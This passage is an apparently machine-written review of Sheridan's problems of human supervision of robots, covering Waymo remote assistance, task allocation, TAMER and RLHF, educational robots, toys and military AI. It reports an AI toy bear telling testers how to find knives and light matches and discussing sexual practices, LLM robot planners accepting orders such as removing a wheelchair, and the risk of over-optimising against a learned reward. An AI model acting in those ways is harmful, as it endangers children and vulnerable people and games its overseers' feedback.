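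The agent's mistake explains only this one case. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under federal review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the software to keep its cars from passing school buses. In Austin, however, a person undid the car's correct action, which is the reverse of the failure Sheridan warned about.

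Waymo describes its agents' help as advice, because the car does all the steering and braking and can reject a suggestion. But Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. Waymo calls the agent's answer one more input to the system, and Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also an input. Markey's office likewise concludes from the Austin case that the agents have significant power over the cars. It suggests that a slow connection or an agent without a US driving licence might have been to blame, but it offers no evidence for either, and the agent in that case was not working overseas.

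The car's ability to reject an agent's advice is a real safeguard when its sensors can check that advice. If an agent proposes a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But when the car requests help with something its own software can't identify, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Koopman has the better argument about requests of that kind.

In Sheridan's terms, a Waymo car is a telerobot because it carries out the task itself and people intervene occasionally. A Tesla driven remotely at 10 mph is briefly a teleoperator. But Waymo divides the job of Sheridan's supervisor among several people. The passenger chooses the destination, an agent answers questions, and engineers reprogram the car. The car usually requests an agent's help, whereas Sheridan's supervisor monitors the machine and decides when to intervene. An agent therefore can't correct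 an error the car hasn't detected, such as driving into a construction zone it has classified as open road.

Remote assistance avoids much of the takeover problem on city streets, where a car can usually stop and wait for an answer. A driver taking over at 65 mph has to understand the situation while the car is moving. Remote assistance offers less protection on a freeway because stopping there is far less safe.

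### Airliners

Aircraft have relied on automation for much longer than cars have. Sheridan divides flying into three layers. Control keeps the aircraft steady from moment to moment, guidance holds its course, height and speed, and navigation sets the route. Automation can handle all three for most of a flight while the pilots supervise. At cruising height, pilots often have more time to respond than drivers do.

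Sheridan also discusses a proposal to replace the second pilot with monitoring from the ground. This could save airlines money, but the remaining pilot would lose a colleague who can catch mistakes. If that pilot fell ill, someone on the ground would have to understand the situation and take over an aircraft that, unlike a car, can't stop.

Regulators have not accepted the idea for airlines. US rules require at least two pilots on airline flights. In Europe, a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency considered the smaller step of letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. It concluded in 2025 that, with present cockpits, nobody could adequately show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The risks included fatigue, the loss of cross-checking and the possible incapacitation of the lone pilot.

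## Five unsolved problems, from instructing robots to deciding what to automate

Sheridan's first research problem is how to determine which tasks a machine can do as well as a person when people and moving robots share work. Whether an airliner needs a second pilot depends partly on the same kind of question. Sheridan wants human factors researchers to use task analysis, which means breaking a job into steps and recording what information each step needs, who decides, who acts and how to tell whether it went well.

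### Dividing the work

The best-known guide to dividing work between people and machines comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. Of the 11 abilities it lists, Fitts and his co-authors thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time, reasoning from particular cases and using judgement. They thought machines were better at fast and forceful movement, repetition, storing information briefly, calculation and doing many things at once.

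Sheridan considers the list outdated because computers have acquired many of the abilities that Fitts assigned to people. Fitts's report had included a warning that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. For *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 people recruited online to judge each statement on the list. Respondents thought machines now surpassed people at detection, perception and long-term memory, though the survey measured beliefs rather than performance.

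Comparing the abilities of people and machines can still show the right way to divide a particular job. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) had 26 people use a tool on a robot arm to remove simulated damage from a screen, a task similar to polishing a fan blade. Pressing where no damage remained created new damage. Participants caused less new damage when they positioned the tool and the robot pressed than when the roles were reversed, and they found the work less tiring and frustrating. Fitts would have recommended this division, which leaves judgement to the person and steady force to the machine.

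Two other results fit the list less well. Participants gave their second-highest acceptance ratings to only watching for errors while the robot did everything, ahead of doing the whole job by hand. They also felt much less autonomy when the robot set the position than when it supplied the force. A list of abilities can't predict such reactions because it leaves out how people feel about the part of the job that remains.

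Sheridan's example of lifting a patient out of bed shows how much a task analysis has to cover. The robot must get its arms under the patient without pinching skin or pulling on a tube, and stop if the patient is in pain. Someone must also decide whether the patient is fit to be moved. All this is harder than making the robot strong enough. An analysis of the lift alone would also miss problems like the one at a Japanese care home studied by the anthropologist James Wright. The home tried a lifting machine called Hug. It could lift the residents, but the staff soon stopped using it because wheeling it from room to room took time they would otherwise have spent with residents.

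Task analysis also supports Sheridan's doubts about general-purpose humanoids, since few jobs need two legs and a head. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges for humanoids, such as opening a door with a round knob. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that he thought home robots were 15 years away. According to Understanding AI (2026), the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated 10 of the 15 tasks within three and a half months.

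But the robots succeeded only 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. The company used 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. In January 2026, Holson published a harder list, which included making a bed and hammering a nail. Seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no solution to any of the tasks on it. Most legged robots also fall over if their motors stop, and Agility Robotics still kept its working humanoids in enclosures away from people.

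Sheridan's doubts were therefore still justified in 2026, at least for robots that have to do useful work at a reasonable speed. That may soon change, because in August the company Generalist announced a model that could complete a new task after one human demonstration.

### Telling a robot what to do

The second problem is how to instruct a robot without unintended consequences. Sheridan points out that guiding a robot's arm through a job, as workers did with Baxter, shows the robot where to go, but not when to go there or what to avoid. If the worker steers the arm around a mug, the robot records the path but not the reason for it. If someone then moves the mug, the robot may follow the same path and hit it.

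Spoken instructions can include reasons and conditions, but they leave a lot out. Sheridan proposes having a computer simulate the result of a command before the robot acts on it. Suppose a supervisor tells a household robot to clear the table after dinner. On a screen, a simulated robot stacks the plates and loads the dishwasher, but then carries a half-full wine glass over a laptop and sweeps a birthday card into the bin with the napkins. The supervisor tells the robot to leave the card alone and to take the glass around the other side of the table. The computer runs the simulation again, and the supervisor sees nothing wrong and tells the robot to start.

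This extends the predictor display, which runs a model of a machine forward in time so that an operator can see where a command will lead. In 1993, a German robot arm on the Space Shuttle, controlled from the ground, caught a floating object despite a delay of about six seconds, because computers on the ground predicted the motion. A kitchen is much harder to simulate than a floating object, and the simulation may leave out that the glass is cracked or that a child is about to run in. If the simulation is wrong, the preview can make things worse by falsely reassuring the supervisor.

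The remedy also assumes that the supervisor will watch the preview. A preview at normal speed takes as long as the job, and someone who has seen 50 harmless ones will be tempted to say "go" without looking at the next. Showing only the risky moments would save time, but the computer would have to recognise them, and if it could do that reliably, the preview would be less necessary.

Another way to teach a robot is to judge its behaviour as it happens. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) did this with Nexi, the robot from the block-building experiment. The trainer held a remote control with one button for approval (+1) and one for disapproval (−1). Nexi chose whether to turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still based on the distance and direction of an object that the trainer could move.

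The learning program, TAMER, matched each press to what Nexi had been doing 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. It used the presses to learn a function R(s, a), which predicted how much the trainer would approve of action *a* when the object was in position *s*. Nexi then took the action with the highest predicted approval. TAMER didn't account for later consequences, so the trainer had to approve the right action in each situation and couldn't just reward Nexi for reaching a goal.

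Nexi learned five behaviours, including going up to the object and stopping at the distance people keep in conversation. The first took 27 minutes of active training, and the others took less than 10 minutes each. But Knox did all the training himself, so it is hard to tell from these times how long an untrained owner would need.

The idea later became important well outside robotics. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes TAMER as one of the first methods close to the one now used to train language models. Both involve learning to predict human approval. In the modern version, people compare a model's answers, engineers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Training by approval has its own unintended consequences. Lambert warns that the prediction only approximates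 what people want, and that training too hard against it gives bad results. The feedback itself can also be biased. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, a 2025 study, examines how a robot's appearance relates to overly positive feedback.

People can now give robots orders in ordinary language, much as Sheridan imagined, because a language model can turn the words into a plan. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Hundt, Azeem and colleagues tested whether several such models would reject harmful orders. Every model accepted at least one order that could cause serious harm, such as taking away a person's wheelchair or crutches. The tests used written orders and no robot, and the models were much older than those of late 2026. The study still exposes a gap in Sheridan's remedy, because a preview protects against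 orders the supervisor didn't mean but not against a supervisor who wants the harmful result.

### What person and robot know of each other

Sheridan's third problem is that a person and a robot each need a model of the other. A supervisor has to know what the robot can sense, what it is likely to do next and when it will stop trying. The robot needs a stored model of what the person wants, can see and already knows. These models overlap. For example, a robot that hands someone a hot pan must account for whether that person knows it is hot.

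Nexi's training shows what happens when the models don't match. Motion-capture cameras tracked the object, and when Knox moved it out of their range, the robot kept acting on its last known position. Knox often didn't notice. Although he had written the software, his mental model of it was then wrong, and his feedback didn't fit the position the robot was using. According to Knox and colleagues, this was the most common cause of failed sessions. After they added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, the remaining four behaviours succeeded one after another.

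Finding out what someone's mental model is can be harder than correcting it. Asking them directly is unreliable because people are often wrong about their own thinking. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Asking people to predict what a robot will do next works better, although two people can make the same prediction for different reasons, and the question may prompt someone to invent a model on the spot.

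Language models have made the problem harder. In *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) argue that people understand these systems either as ordinary machines, which do the same thing each time, or as human colleagues. Both comparisons mislead, because the systems can outperform people at one task and fail unexpectedly at another. Someone who hears a robot talk fluently about cooking may reasonably but wrongly expect that it can crack an egg.

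Many experiments also mislead participants about the robot. In research on social robots, a person, often hidden, commonly operates some or all of the machine. Maure and Bruno's *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025) reviewed 70 studies and found that people did at least some of the robot's sensing or acting in 22. Their search favoured autonomous robots, so the proportion across the field is probably higher. When the operator is hidden, the study measures responses to a robot that nobody has yet built.

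### Robots that teach and robots that children program

Sheridan's fourth problem, robots in education, goes back to Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who developed the programming language Logo with colleagues in the late 1960s. Children used it to drive a small floor robot called a turtle, which drew a line as it moved. To draw a square, a child tells the turtle to go forward 100 steps and turn right 90 degrees, four times over. For a triangle with equal sides, many children try a turn of 60 degrees because that is the angle inside the triangle, but the turtle then draws half a hexagon. It has to turn 120 degrees, which children can work out by walking the path themselves.

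A child who programs the Logo turtle acts as its supervisor. Papert hoped that this would teach children to think more systematically in general. Roy Pea and Midian Kurland tested this in the 1980s and found that children who had spent a year programming in Logo planned a set of classroom chores no better than children who hadn't. Their result counts against Papert's broader claim, though it doesn't rule out gains in geometry or gains from better teaching.

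Most recent work reverses the roles and makes the robot a tutor or a fellow pupil. A 2018 review by Tony Belpaeme and colleagues concluded that such robots improve learning and can achieve results similar to those of human tutors on narrow tasks. But a robot usually costs much more than a tablet, so it also has to do better than the same lesson on a screen. Paul Vogt and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 194 Dutch children aged five and six, who had seven English vocabulary lessons. Children who used a robot and a tablet learned no more words than those who used only a tablet.

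A robot might help more over a longer period, or lose its appeal once the novelty wears off. Few studies could detect either effect. In the review by Maure and Bruno, about two-thirds of all studies lasted a single session and none lasted more than a year. About four-fifths of the education studies took place outside the laboratory, often in schools, which was a higher share than in other fields.

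### Toys, trust and privacy

Sheridan thinks the fifth problem, about culture, fears and values, is probably the most important. Social robots were already raising such questions in the late 1990s, when Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet at MIT. Kismet was a robotic head that moved its eyebrows, ears and lips in response to a person's face and tone of voice. Visitors talked to it as if it understood words, though it didn't.

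Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, worries that robotic toys leave less room for imagination. A child has to invent what an ordinary doll thinks and feels, whereas a robot supplies its own responses and the child reacts to them. Her account is plausible, but a single laboratory session can't test it properly.

Mattel's Hello Barbie, which went on sale in 2015, recorded what a child said while she held down a button and sent the recording to a company's servers, where software chose a reply from about 8,000 prewritten lines. Parents objected to the recording, and Mattel later discontinued the doll. Newer toys use language models to compose their replies. In November 2025, the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund reported that Kumma, a teddy bear running on an OpenAI model, had told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and had discussed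 sexual practices. Its maker temporarily withdrew it. A reviewer could have read all of Hello Barbie's lines in advance, but the maker of a toy that composes new replies can only test a sample of them.

Robots that don't talk also raise privacy concerns. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that workers hired to label pictures taken by test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner had shared some of them online, including one of a woman on the toilet. The same risk applies to any household robot that remote staff can steer, because the operator has to see the room.

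An older patient who trusts a robot too little won't let it lift them, and one who trusts it too much may not object when it makes a mistake. The research covers these patients poorly. Health was the largest field in Maure and Bruno's review, but only 11% of all the studies included anyone aged 65 or over.

An experiment at Georgia Tech in 2016 suggests that too much trust in robots is dangerous, although most of the participants were young adults. Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit, even though half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. People should not trust any robot that much, because a supervisor who trusts a machine completely is no longer supervising it. They can reasonably rely on a machine for a particular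 task that it has performed well many times.

### Jobs, weapons and the duty to help

*Robots may be able to lift, drive, and chat* presents several of these issues as trade-offs that Sheridan wants human factors researchers to address. Robots might create or remove jobs, raise or lower people's sense of their own worth, and improve or threaten security.

The effect of factory robots on jobs has depended on the country. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that in the United States between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new jobs in services offset those lost in manufacturing. Neither study covers robots that could move between many kinds of work. On self-worth, the polishing experiment suggests that a worker may mind losing the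 decisions more than losing the physical effort.

The gravest question Sheridan raises is whether robots should make decisions to kill. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), but no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

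"Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target, or that an officer has ten seconds to cancel a strike the machine has selected. The difference matters, and human factors researchers can study it by measuring how often people catch a wrong target with a given display and amount of time, and whether they still catch it after a hundred correct ones. Their methods can't establish whether a machine should be allowed to kill, even if it never picks the wrong target.

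Sheridan argues that human factors specialists have a duty to help settle such questions, but he doubts that their methods are adequate. His doubt is justified for questions of value, on which the specialists have no more authority than anyone else. The duty is easier to defend if it is limited to providing evidence about what people can do, because a policy that relies on human control won't work if people can't exercise that control.

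It is unclear whether the field of human factors is in a position to help with these problems. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, argue that it has fallen behind on AI and lost influence in robotics, where Sheridan's own work was once prominent. At a leading robotics conference in 2024, 9% of the 134 papers had the word "human" in the title, but the proceedings rarely cited human factors research. Most of the specialists who replied to an earlier version of their argument disagreed, and pointed to the field's effect on safety, standards and regulation. De Winter and Eisma answer that researchers often help write rules only after a company has introduced a technology and something has gone wrong. Such a delay would be a problem with lifting robots and a much more serious one with weapons.
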